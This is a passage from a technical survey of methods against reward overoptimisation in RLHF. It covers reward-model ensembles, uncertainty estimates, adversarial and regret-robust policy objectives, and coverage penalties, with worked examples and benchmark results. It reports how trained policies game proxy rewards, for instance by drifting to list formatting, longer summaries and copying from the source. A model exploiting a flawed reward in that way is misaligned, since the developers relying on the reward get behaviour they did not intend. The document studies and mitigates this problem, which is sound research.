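- Uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO) uses μ − λσ², where σ² is the variance of the scores and λ sets the size of the penalty.

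The mean offers little protection, because one member's large overestimate can raise it. WCO protects against an overestimate as long as at least one member doesn't share it, but a single low score also gives a good response a low reward. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) also tried the median and the mean minus one standard deviation. The table applies each rule to C at β = 0.5. A and B keep their rewards of 1 and 0 because all four models agree on them.

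| Rule | C's reward | C's share of the policy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 4 | 97% | −0.95 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 64% | −0.32 |
| UWO, λ = 0.1 | 1.83 | 32% | 0.29 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −0.10 | 1.0% | 0.87 |
| UWO, λ = 0.5 | −0.88 | 0.2% | 0.89 |
| WCO | −2 | 0.02% | 0.89 |

The median does worse than the mean here because it leaves out the fourth model, which is the accurate one. UWO works with λ = 0.5 but not with λ = 0.1. A suitable λ depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance. Correcting the loss for flipped labels changes that scale, so a developer who makes this correction will probably have to choose λ again.

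Pessimism can also produce a worse policy. If C deserved a 4 and the fourth model were mistaken, the mean would give a policy with a true value of 2.89, while WCO would still give 0.89. The four scores are the same whether the fourth model is right or wrong, so a rule that uses only the scores cannot distinguish the two cases.

These rules also require the members' scores to share a common zero. Comparisons don't determine that zero, so training could have added 6 to all of the fourth model's scores. They would then be 7, 6 and 4, which rank the responses exactly as before, but the ensemble would appear to agree about C and disagree about A and B. WCO would give rewards of 1, 0 and 4, and the policy would put 97% of its probability on C. Eisenstein and colleagues guard against this by adding a small term to the reward-model loss that squares the sum of the two scores in each training pair.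 This pulls every member's scores towards zero. The mean doesn't need this correction, because adding a constant to every response's reward leaves the policy unchanged.

### An effective reward from a limited adversary

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, WCO and UWO from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as a random quantity with distribution p. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score the same probability, 1/k. An imaginary adversary replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q, and pays a price for moving away from p:

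r̃ = minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p).

The adversary does best by multiplying each score's probability by exp(−r/β) and rescaling, which moves weight towards the low scores. Call the result Q*. Rewriting r in terms of Q*, much as in the check of the optimal policy, turns the adversary's objective into

β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

Only the first term depends on Q, and it vanishes when Q = Q*. What remains is the effective reward:

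r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

Developers can replace the ordinary reward with r̃ and leave the rest of policy training unchanged. For C at β = 0.5, the average of exp(−2r) over the four models is 13.65, its logarithm is 2.61, and the effective reward is −1.31. The adversary puts almost all the weight on the fourth model, which lowers the expected reward to −2 and incurs the adversary a penalty of 0.5 × log 4, or 0.69. The resulting policy assigns a probability of 89% to A, 11% to B and about 0.1% to C. Its true value is about 0.89, the same as for a policy trained on the true reward.

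The older rules appear as β changes. With a very large β, the adversary cannot afford to move, and r̃ equals the mean. With β close to zero, moving costs nothing, and r̃ falls to the lowest score, as in WCO. Between these limits, expanding the logarithm in powers of 1/β gives

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + terms for skewness and higher moments.

If the scores are normally distributed, the extra terms are zero and UWO with λ = 1/(2β) is exact. C's scores are far from normal, and the approximation becomes inaccurate as β falls.

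| β | Effective reward of C | Variance formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.13 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.38 |
| 1 | −0.62 | −2.0 |
| 0.5 | −1.31 | −6.5 |
| 0.1 | −1.86 | −42.5 |

At β = 0.5 the variance formula gives −6.5, although no member scores C below −2. This figure uses the variance estimate of Hahami and colleagues, which divides by k − 1. Dividing by k, as Coste and colleagues do, gives −4.25, which is still below every member's score. Including the skewness term makes the result worse, because for these scores the series converges only when β is above about 1.8.

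This excess is harmless for C, which is a bad response anyway, but it can do harm for other responses. If a fourth response, D, has scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1, every model rates it at least as high as A. The variance formula still gives D a reward of 0, below A's 1, while the exact formula gives D 1.69.

Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles because a few models give poor estimates of skewness and higher moments. But the variance estimate is also poor, with a relative error that they put at about 71% for five members. They also point out that the variance formula can give a reward below every member's score. The exact formula always stays within the range of the scores, which seems better for a reward that a policy will optimise for thousands of steps.

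The paper contains no experiments. It uses the same β for the adversary as for the policy's KL penalty, and this choice matters a good deal in practice. The policy's β limits how far the policy may move, while the adversary's β represents how wrong the reward models may be, and a developer could have firm views about one but not the other. Hahami and colleagues say they tie the two for simplicity and that a multiple of β would also work.

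This is a strong assumption with realistic numbers. For an ensemble of k models, r̃ is never more than β log k above the lowest score. With five models and β = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.016, so using the effective reward is almost the same as WCO. The matching variance coefficient, 1/(2β), is 50, whereas Coste and colleagues got good results with coefficients of 0.1 and 0.5. With β = 4, C's effective reward of 1.50 still exceeds A's, and the policy raises C's probability from 5% to about 6%.

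The pessimism comes entirely from guarding against the worst case, not from treating the reward as uncertain. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version with no adversary, which averages exp(r/β) over the possible rewards and so reverses the signs in the formula. This version raises C's reward from the mean of 2.5 to 3.86 and gives C about 96% of the policy's probability.

### What reward ensembles achieved in tests

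Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-reward design with open models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold score and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They added label noise to one version of the data by reversing 25% of the labels, to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They then trained five proxy reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each, on the same data. The five differed only in the scoring layer's random starting values and the order of the examples. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

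With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the ensembles' final gold score was up to about 30% higher than the average for a single reward model with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. WCO and UWO showed no overoptimisation in either case, but the ensemble mean did with noisy labels. These percentages depend on where the reward's zero lies, so the shapes of the curves are better evidence.

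Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Under PPO with no KL penalty, WCO and UWO reduced it without eliminating it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, removed the rest without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model trained on the noisy labels needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which reduced performance considerably. Coste and colleagues also measured the variance among the five proxy reward models' scores for the policy's responses. With noisy labels, this variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the mean score, but only by about 20% under UWO with λ = 0.1. Training on the mean had drawn the policy towards responses that some of the models scored too highly.

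The noisy labels had already raised the variance at the start of training, so some of the damage from wrong labels appears as disagreement between ensemble members, probably because each network memorises the mistakes differently. Wrong labels also shrink reward gaps, but this doesn't appear as disagreement because it affects every member alike. That is a reason to correct the loss even if the policy stage uses an ensemble.

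Eisenstein and colleagues got more mixed results with human preference labels. They suspected that the members of an ensemble are too alike when they share a pretrained network. To test this, they pretrained five T5 language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. These had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. At the largest size, accuracy on summarising Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

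This diversity improved the results. When the largest models chose the best of 64 summaries, the chosen summary beat the starting policy's output 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of models that shared their pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble from separate pretraining runs. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged the comparisons. The rule for combining the models' rewards mattered less than diversity, though the mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. Coste and colleagues used the less diverse kind of ensemble, in which all the proxy reward models shared their pretraining. Their favourable results may be partly due to labels that came from a reward model instead of from people.

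In the reinforcement learning runs, Eisenstein and colleagues still found overoptimisation, though least with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. They found more of it when the judge was a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not seen the preference data than when the judge was trained on that data. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of responses were formatted as lists. After training, the proportion rose to roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members. Policies trained to summarise well wrote summaries twice as long as before and copied more from the source. On another task, where the reward was factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

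The ensembles did not detect these habits because all their members rewarded them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that members' scores tend to differ near the boundary between good and bad responses, but may extrapolate in the same direction once a policy has moved far from the training data. In the three-response example, this would mean that all four models score C at 4. The variance is then zero, so the mean, WCO, UWO and the effective reward all equal 4. The policy puts about 97% of its probability on C and has a true value of −0.95.

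A larger ensemble helps only if some training runs produce a model that scores C correctly. If a quarter of runs did, all the members of an ensemble of four independent models would score C incorrectly 32% of the time, and all the members of an ensemble of five would do so 24% of the time. If the error comes from the data, for example because annotators liked lists, training with more random seeds will not reveal it. In Coste and colleagues' tests, adding a fourth member improved the result noticeably, but adding a fifth hardly improved it.

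### Uncertainty from a single network

An ensemble of five full reward models takes about five times the computation of a single model, both to train and to score every response during policy training. Ensembles that share most of the network need less computation. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, describes several designs. One uses separate small scoring heads on one frozen language model (reward-robust RLHF uses heads of this kind). Another uses separate low-rank adapters (LoRA), which adjust all layers through a small number of extra parameters. A third uses dropout, switching off random units to measure how much the score changes. Sharing removes some of the diversity that helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. Earlier work cited in *UMM-RM* (2025) found LoRA ensembles more effective against overoptimisation than ensembles of linear heads.

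A Bayesian last layer needs only one network and one scoring head. The network turns a prompt and response into a vector of features z, and the reward is a weighted sum, θᵀz. The method keeps a normal distribution over the weights θ instead of a single best value, which gives the reward a standard deviation of

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = cI + Σ(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

The sum runs over the training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, and c is the strength of the prior. H is large along any direction in which the compared responses often differed. Suppose 1,000 pairs differ by one unit in a feature for correctness, only 10 differ by one unit in a feature for length, and c = 1. The standard deviation is then about 0.03 for the weight on correctness and 0.30 for the weight on length. A policy that drives responses to extreme lengths therefore quickly produces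 responses whose rewards are uncertain.

This estimate adds one matrix calculation to the ordinary scoring pass, but its raw scale needs checking. The formula above is the simplified version used in *RewardUQ*. The full version multiplies each pair's contribution by the slope of the sigmoid, which is at most 0.25, so the simplified uncertainty is too small by a factor of two or more when data dominate the prior. The estimate can also miss errors in the feature vector. If the network gives C nearly the same features as a good, common response, u will be small and the reward will be wrong. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by making both the features and the final weights random, and by pushing most of them towards zero so that few superficial cues can influence the score. Another method,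 AdvPO, turns last-layer uncertainty into a region of plausible reward functions and trains the policy against a pessimistic one, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge and shrinks with more data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is variation in the judgements themselves. His quantile reward model estimates the second kind. It learns the quantiles of the ratings that a response would receive, using a loss that penalises overestimates and underestimates unequally. For the 10% quantile, the loss penalises an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the prediction settles where a tenth of ratings fall below it.

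Suppose such a model predicts that three quarters of people would rate C at 4 and the rest at −2. These numbers match the ensemble's scores, but they now describe how people's ratings differ. C's average rating really is 2.5, so lowering its reward is a decision to protect people from responses they would strongly dislike, not a correction for error. Dorka makes that decision explicit with a utility of −E[exp(−λr)], which ranks responses in the same order as the effective reward with β = 1/λ. He reports that a policy trained this way produced fewer extremely bad responses.

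Training with this method requires absolute ratings, such as helpfulness scores. Dorka's model, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, scored 91.2 on the RewardBench test of reward models, against 83.6 for a Bradley-Terry model on the same base. Most of that difference probably comes from the ratings, since ArmoRM, which has the same base and predicts single values from ratings, scored 90.8.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, add a calibration step. Their reward model predicts quantiles, uses the median as the reward and treats the width of an interval around it as the uncertainty. They use held-out examples with known ratings to find how many neighbouring quantile bands the interval must span to contain, say, 90% of those ratings. This procedure, called conformal prediction, guarantees the same coverage for new responses whatever the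 shape of the distribution.

The guarantee requires new responses to be exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference. Response shift breaks this condition. The interval may still widen usefully, but 90% coverage is no longer guaranteed once overoptimisation begins.

Pan and colleagues use reward uncertainty inside GRPO, giving less weight to responses with wide uncertainty intervals when computing advantages. In their example, a group of four answers includes a concise, correct one scored at 8 and a long-winded one wrongly scored at 20. The group's mean is 9, so without this weighting, GRPO's normalisation gives the correct answer an advantage of −0.15 and the long-winded one +1.66.

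*RewardUQ* compared four of the designs: small-head ensembles, LoRA ensembles, dropout and a Bayesian last layer. It gave each model credit for confident correct predictions on RewardBench and penalised confident wrong ones, counting a prediction as confident if the two responses' reward intervals didn't overlap. The Bayesian layer came first in most settings, but small-head ensembles beat it when the training data were UltraFeedback. The starting network mattered more than the method. Designs that keep the network frozen did well if it was already a good reward model and poorly if it was a general language model. All four designs were reasonably well calibrated on a fixed test set, but the comparison involved no policy training, so it doesn't show how the estimates behave on the responses of an optimised policy.

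### Penalising unfamiliar responses

All the estimates so far start from the reward and its possible errors. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure how unusual a response looks to the reward model. They take the reward model's internal features at a chosen layer and train a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce them. The training examples are ordinary responses sampled from the policy, so they need prompts but no preference labels. On familiar responses the predictor is accurate. On strange ones it tends to fail, and the method, which they call caution, subtracts its squared error from the reward:

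r(x, y) − λ · ‖predicted features − actual features‖².

Scoring takes two more forward passes, which can run in parallel with the first. Yu and colleagues tested the method on best-of-n sampling with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the predictor on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and applied it to GSM8K, MATH-500 (harder maths) and BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

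| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best n | BIG-Bench Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

Subtracting the penalty from the reward prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. But using the penalty alone, which picks the most typical response and ignores the reward, did nearly as well as the combination on GSM8K and better on the other two sets. At n = 512 on GSM8K, adding the reward to the penalty gained less than a point. These results are good evidence that typical answers are safer than the ones this reward model scores highest, but weaker evidence that the method identifies where the reward is wrong. A majority vote over the final answers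 also favours typical responses and would be a natural comparison.

The design depends on keeping the predictor imperfect. Larger predictors reproduced the features with about half the error of small ones, but they also reproduced unfamiliar features well and so detected less. Their accuracy at the largest n was 78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82% for the small ones. Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network reduced accuracy further, to 75% or less for every mix of penalty and reward.

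| Source of the estimate | Cost | What it needs | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of full models | k reward models to train and run | Scores with a common zero and scale | Errors that all members share |
| Shared network with several heads or adapters | Little more than one model | The same, and a good starting network | As above, with less diversity |
| Bayesian last layer | One pass and a matrix calculation | Rescaling; informative features | Flaws that the features do not register |
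| Quantile model | One model | Absolute ratings; calibration data like the policy's responses | Errors in regions with no ratings |
| Prediction error (caution) | Two extra passes | Typical responses; a chosen λ | Common errors; rare but good responses |

Prediction error could complement an ensemble because it can catch a mistake that all the models share, which no rule for combining their scores can detect. If all four models score C at 4, their scores show no disagreement, but C is still rare under the reference policy, so its features may be harder to predict. The penalty would have to take 3 points off C just to bring it level with A. Prediction error is a squared distance between feature vectors, so developers would have to use trusted evaluations to decide how many reward points to subtract for a given error. Yu and colleagues also used the penalty only to choose among finished samples.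 A policy trained against it could learn to produce wrong answers with predictable features, much as the policies in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests learned to write lists.

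## Choosing a policy against the worst case in a set of reward functions

Worst-case optimisation (WCO) gives each response the lowest score it receives from any model in the ensemble. Different responses can get their lowest scores from different models, so the resulting rewards may match no single model. A less severe approach takes a set of plausible reward functions, called an uncertainty set, and evaluates each policy with the one function in the set that is worst for that policy overall. It then chooses the policy that does best under this evaluation.

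Suppose one model scores response E at 4 and response F at −2, while a second model does the reverse. WCO assigns −2 to both. A policy that gives each response half the time averages 1 under either model, so no reward function in the set gives it an average of −2. In the three-response example, the two approaches agree because the fourth model's score is the lowest for every response. A policy's lowest average across the models is never below the average of its responses' lowest scores, so taking the worst case for the whole policy is never more pessimistic than taking it for each response separately.

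### AdvPO and its last-layer adversary

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, applied this idea to language models in a method called AdvPO. Like the Bayesian last layer, it treats the reward as θᵀz with fixed features z. The uncertainty set contains all weights close enough to the fitted weights θ̂:

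(θ − θ̂)ᵀM(θ − θ̂) ≤ δ².

The matrix M is the sum of zzᵀ over the training responses, plus a small constant on the diagonal. Like H in the Bayesian last layer, M is large where data are plentiful, so the set is narrow there.

The policy maximises its worst-case advantage over a set of reference responses, minus the usual KL penalty. These can be any acceptable answers, such as the ones annotators preferred. Let g be the policy's average features minus the average features of the reference responses. The adversary's best choice has an exact formula:

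θ_worst = θ̂ − δM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g),

which lowers the policy's advantage from gᵀθ̂ to gᵀθ̂ − δ√(gᵀM⁻¹g). PPO then trains on the rewards that θ_worst gives. As the policy moves, g changes and so does the adversary.

In the earlier example with two features, correctness and length, suppose M has entries of 1,001 for correctness and 11 for length. The fitted weights are 1 and 0.2, and the policy's answers exceed the references by 0.5 in correctness and 2 in length. With δ = 1, the adversary lowers the weight on correctness only to 0.999 but moves the weight on length from 0.2 to −0.10. The policy's advantage drops from 0.90 to 0.30, and extra length now lowers the reward. If the policy then writes shorter answers than the references, the length entry of g becomes negative and the adversary raises the weight on length again. The policy therefore settles near the references' average length, while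 more correct answers still earn a higher reward.

The same example shows where AdvPO is less pessimistic than a penalty on each response. If the policy writes answers two units longer than the references on half the prompts and two units shorter on the rest, the average difference is zero, so AdvPO subtracts nothing. A per-response penalty with the same δ subtracts 0.60 from every answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic in general, but they compare the two penalties at the same δ, and a developer could also make a per-response penalty milder by reducing its coefficient.

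Subtracting the reference responses keeps the adversary from merely reducing the weight on a feature that all acceptable answers share, which would not help distinguish better answers from worse ones. But the set still leaves out some plausible reward functions, and its size does not show this. The bound behind it assumes an infinitely wide network, and the method drops a constant term that covers errors in the features. M also counts the features of each response separately, not the differences within pairs. If both responses in every pair were long, M would show little uncertainty about length, even though the comparisons would contain no evidence about whether people like it.

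Zhang and colleagues first tested AdvPO with artificial labels. They labelled the pairs with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, reversed 30% of the labels at random, and trained a 7-billion-parameter proxy on the result with the ordinary logistic loss. With no KL penalty, PPO's gold reward rose and then fell on both datasets. AdvPO's gold reward stayed high, and its policy remained closer to the reference policy. The last-layer uncertainty also tracked the gap between proxy and gold reward, whereas disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models did not track it reliably on the summarisation data. The experiment combined noisy labels with a robust policy objective but did not use a robust loss, so the set of reward functions was centred on a reward model that the reversed labels had already distorted.

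They then trained on human preferences with β = 0.05. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses in both orders, and three people judged the pairs where its verdicts conflicted or it called a tie. The table shows the percentages of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost, and the rest were ties.

| Opponent | Dialogue (200 prompts) | Summaries (100 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 to 20.0 | 75 to 18 |
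| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 to 25.0 | 55 to 39 |
| Same uncertainty, penalty per response | 36.0 to 24.5 | 67 to 30 |
| Ensemble of three 3B models, penalty per response | 43.0 to 30.5 | 77 to 20 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 to 30.5 | 74 to 17 |

AdvPO won every comparison, but the reference responses may explain much of its lead. On summaries, the full method beat both PPO and AdvPO without references by 57 points. When PPO also had the references, AdvPO's lead fell to 16 points, with a standard error of about 10. The per-response version had no references, so AdvPO's win over it doesn't isolate the benefit of judging the whole policy. Comparing that version with AdvPO without references would have isolated it, but the results don't include that comparison.

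### From worst-case value to worst-case regret

AdvPO compares the policy with fixed reference responses, whereas Wang and colleagues' distributionally robust regret optimisation compares it with the best policy available under the same reward function. The policy's shortfall against that best policy is its regret, and the method minimises the largest regret over the uncertainty set.

Their set is simpler than AdvPO's. For each prompt, it contains every list of rewards whose absolute differences from the proxy scores sum to at most δ. Formally, they start with distributions over reward functions and limit their Wasserstein distance from the proxy, a measure of how far probability mass must move. Since a policy's expected reward depends only on each response's mean reward, this reduces to the set above. The adversary can choose a different list for every prompt, while AdvPO's adversary has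 to use one set of weights for all prompts. The set also doesn't depend on where the reward model is uncertain, so disagreement about C in the three-response example would not give the adversary more freedom with C than with A.

Write r̂ᵢ for the proxy score of response i and πᵢ for its probability. An adversary that attacks value should spend the whole budget on lowering the policy's most likely response, so the worst-case value is

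Σ πᵢr̂ᵢ − δ · maxᵢ πᵢ.

An adversary that attacks regret should do something quite different: raise a response that the policy neglects. Raising response i by δ makes the best available reward r̂ᵢ + δ, but it also adds δπᵢ to the policy's own reward. The worst-case regret is therefore

δ + maxᵢ(r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πᵢr̂ᵢ.

Regret robustness guards against missing a response that turns out to be good. Overoptimisation looks more like relying on a response that turns out to be bad, which is the mistake value robustness guards against, so it is less obvious that regret is the right target.

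The regret problem can be solved exactly by lowering the largest values of r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ to a common level t. Response i reaches t when its probability πᵢ is (r̂ᵢ − t)/δ. The solution starts with t at the top score and lowers it, giving each response that scores above t the probability it needs. It stops when the probabilities sum to one, or earlier if further hedging would reduce proxy reward by more than it reduces regret. Any leftover probability goes to the top response.

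For scores of 2.5, 1 and 0 with δ = 2, the level stops at 0.75. The first response gets a probability of (2.5 − 0.75)/2 = 0.875, the second gets (1 − 0.75)/2 = 0.125, and the third gets 0 because its score is below the level. The value objective always has a solution that splits the probability equally among the top few responses. For these scores, the worst-case value is 0.5 with one response, 0.75 with two and 0.5 with three, so the solution is to assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

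### When the proxy ranking is right and when it is wrong

Wang and colleagues prove that the regret policy has at least as high a true reward as the value policy whenever the proxy ranks the responses correctly, even if it gets the distances between them wrong. The three-response example can test both a correct ranking, with scores of 2.5, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and an incorrect one, with the same scores for C, A and B. The second set is the mean scores of the ensemble that overrates C.

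| Objective | Probabilities for scores 2.5, 1, 0 | True value if these are A, B, C | True value if these are C, A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest proxy score | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Regret, δ = 2 | 0.875, 0.125, 0 | 0.875 | −0.75 |
| Value, δ = 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Regret, δ = 4 | 0.667, 0.292, 0.042 | 0.625 | −0.375 |
| Value, δ = 4 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 | 0 |

The theorem holds in the third column, but the policy with no robustness does best there. If developers know the ranking is right, they should choose the top response. The theorem establishes that regret robustness reduces performance less than value robustness when neither is needed. The value policy does better than the regret policy in the last column, where caution is needed.

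A budget of 2 is too small to include the true rewards in that last column, since C's score alone is wrong by 3.5. A budget of 4 includes them, but the regret policy still gives C two thirds of the probability. Its guarantee still holds, because it only limits how far the policy falls short of the best one. The policy can still do worse than the reference policy, whose true value was 0.45.

Comparing with the reference policy, as AdvPO does, gives such a guarantee if the set contains the true reward. With the same set and δ = 4, the best policy under this comparison is the reference policy itself, so the true value is 0.45 under either labelling. When the ranking is right, this is 0.175 lower than the regret policy's value. The choice of comparison therefore depends on which mistakes the developer expects from the reward model.

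The two objectives in the table also contain no reference policy, so as the budget grows, both move the policy towards equal probability for every response instead of back to the reference. This is harmless with three responses, but over all possible strings of text the policy would produce mostly nonsense. In practice, the algorithm spreads probability only among responses that the current policy generates.

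### The GRPO bonus and the growing budget

No one can list every possible response to a prompt, so Wang and colleagues approximate the regret objective within the groups that GRPO already samples. They first replace the maximum in the regret formula with a smooth version, whose temperature τ spreads the adversary's attention over several responses. The gradient then has the same form as in ordinary policy training, with a bonus added to each reward. For a group of G responses, let pₖ be response k's probability divided by the group's total, and rescale δ to the size of the group. With aₖ = r̂ₖ − δpₖ, the new reward is

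r̂ₖ + δG · exp(aₖ/τ) / Σⱼ[exp(aⱼ/τ)/pⱼ].

GRPO normalises these rewards within the group as usual. The change adds almost no computation, because the sampler already has the probabilities.

The bonus is largest for a response with a high proxy score and a low probability, such as C. For example, a group might contain one copy each of C, A and B. With the ensemble's mean scores, the responses' reference probabilities, τ = 2 and δ = 7.5, C's bonus is 1.11, compared with 0.10 for A and 0.07 for B, so the robust correction initially pushes the policy towards C. If C's probability later reaches 90% and the other two have 5% each, C's bonus falls to 0.06 and A's rises to 0.70, but C's total of 2.56 is still above A's 1.70. The bonus slows the collapse onto one response, but it doesn't take into account that the response is bad.

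The budget grows during training:

δ = δ₀ + α · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The paper's description of the actual runs leaves out δ₀ and averages the KL divergence over 20 updates. The reason for tying the budget to KL is an inequality about the average size of the reward error, |r̂ − r*|, where r* is the true reward. For any λ > 0,

average error under π ≤ [KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref exp(λ · error)] / λ.

The second term is fixed, so the bound grows only with KL. In the three-response example, the policy trained on the mean score at β = 0.5 has a KL divergence of 1.40. The error is 3.5 for C and zero for the other responses, so the second term is 0.96 at λ = 1. The bound is 2.36, and the actual average error is 2.25, up from 0.18 under the reference policy. KL is a good signal here because the error arises from moving towards C. KL would not reflect errors present from the start, such as those from prompt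 shift, and without δ₀ the budget would be zero at the beginning of training.

### The benchmark against other methods

The PPO and GRPO peaks given earlier come from a larger benchmark by Wang and colleagues. They trained the same 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each method for 300 updates, using 16 responses per prompt and five random seeds. The main proxy had 184 million parameters and 85.7% agreement with the gold evaluator. Again, no method used a KL penalty. The table gives each method's highest gold reward, as a gain over the starting model, along with the proxy gain and KL divergence at that point.

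| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at peak | KL at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, smooth bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| UWO ensemble | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
| Mean of ensemble | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |
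| Value (DRO) | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

BSPO avoids tokens that the preference data don't support, and InfoRM trains the reward model to discard irrelevant information. The full regret method came first, 0.16 ahead of GRPO. Value robustness came last, well below methods with no robustness. This fits the argument that value robustness is too pessimistic when the proxy's ranking is mostly right.

The fourth row deserves more attention than the paper gives it. It shows the most direct version of the regret method, which gives the whole bonus to the response with the highest aₖ and scored slightly below both PPO and GRPO. The regret method's lead over GRPO therefore depends on smoothing the bonus and letting the budget grow, both of which helped in an ablation. The 0.64 gap between the first and last rows overstates the effect of switching from value to regret, since the first row also includes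 these changes.

The gold evaluator labelled the 20,000 pairs used to fine-tune the proxy, though it never supplied rewards for policy updates. A pilot comparison of proxy and gold scores provided the initial estimate of the budget, and gold scores on held-out prompts guided the choice of the remaining hyperparameters. For the regret method this included a search over budgets, values of α and temperatures, but the paper describes no comparable search for UWO, BSPO or InfoRM. Choosing the peak also requires gold scores, because proxy scores would not show when to stop. A lead of 0.16 could shrink considerably if every method received the same tuning, or if a model not used in the set-up did the final scoring.

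UWO's lower score may also partly reflect weaker reward models, because the five ensemble members were small models from different families, not copies of the main proxy.

Wang and colleagues repeated the benchmark with two other proxies. When the proxy agreed with the gold evaluator on 95.2% of pairs, the methods ended with similar results. When it agreed on only 73.6%, overoptimisation was worse and the methods differed more, but the regret method's clearest improvement came with the 85.7% proxy. This seems plausible because the method relies on the proxy's ranking, so it should help most when the proxy makes enough errors to correct but is still accurate enough to guide it.

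### Limiting the policy to what the data cover

Another way to avoid the worst case is to restrict the policy and leave the reward unchanged. The KL penalty already does this crudely, since it measures distance from the reference policy regardless of where the reward model is accurate. Two methods use a more relevant measure of distance.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, proposed behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO). It models the distribution of the next token in the reward model's training responses, and calls a token unsupported if that distribution gives it zero probability. BSPO replaces the critic's estimate of future reward with the lowest possible value for unsupported tokens and keeps the estimate for supported ones, which also lowers the value of earlier tokens that tend to lead to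 unsupported ones. Once the policy uses only supported tokens, its value estimates are the same as they would be without BSPO, so the method adds no general pessimism within the data.

Dai and colleagues tested whether support predicts reward accuracy by comparing responses generated during training with those of the initial model. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the responses were supported and 58.1% when they were not. Lack of support is therefore a useful warning sign, but a single unsupported token makes a whole response count as unsupported, so the unsupported group may contain longer responses. Support is also binary, so BSPO would leave C's inflated score unchanged because C appears in the preference data. Real language models rarely give a token exactly zero probability, so the method needs a threshold. Wang and colleagues used 0.0001, and their result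 for BSPO may depend on that choice.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, keep the penalty gradual but make it steeper. They replace the KL divergence with a form of the chi-squared divergence:

maximise E[r̂(x, y)] − β · E[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], with y drawn from π.

The second expectation measures coverage. It equals 1 when the policy matches the reference policy and rises quickly when the policy favours responses that were rare in the data. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average reward error under the policy is at most the square root of the product of the coverage value and the mean squared error under the reference policy. The policy that puts 64% on C has a KL divergence of only 1.40, but its coverage value is 8.4. The mean squared error under the reference policy is 0.61, so the bound is 2.27, just above the actual error of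 2.25.

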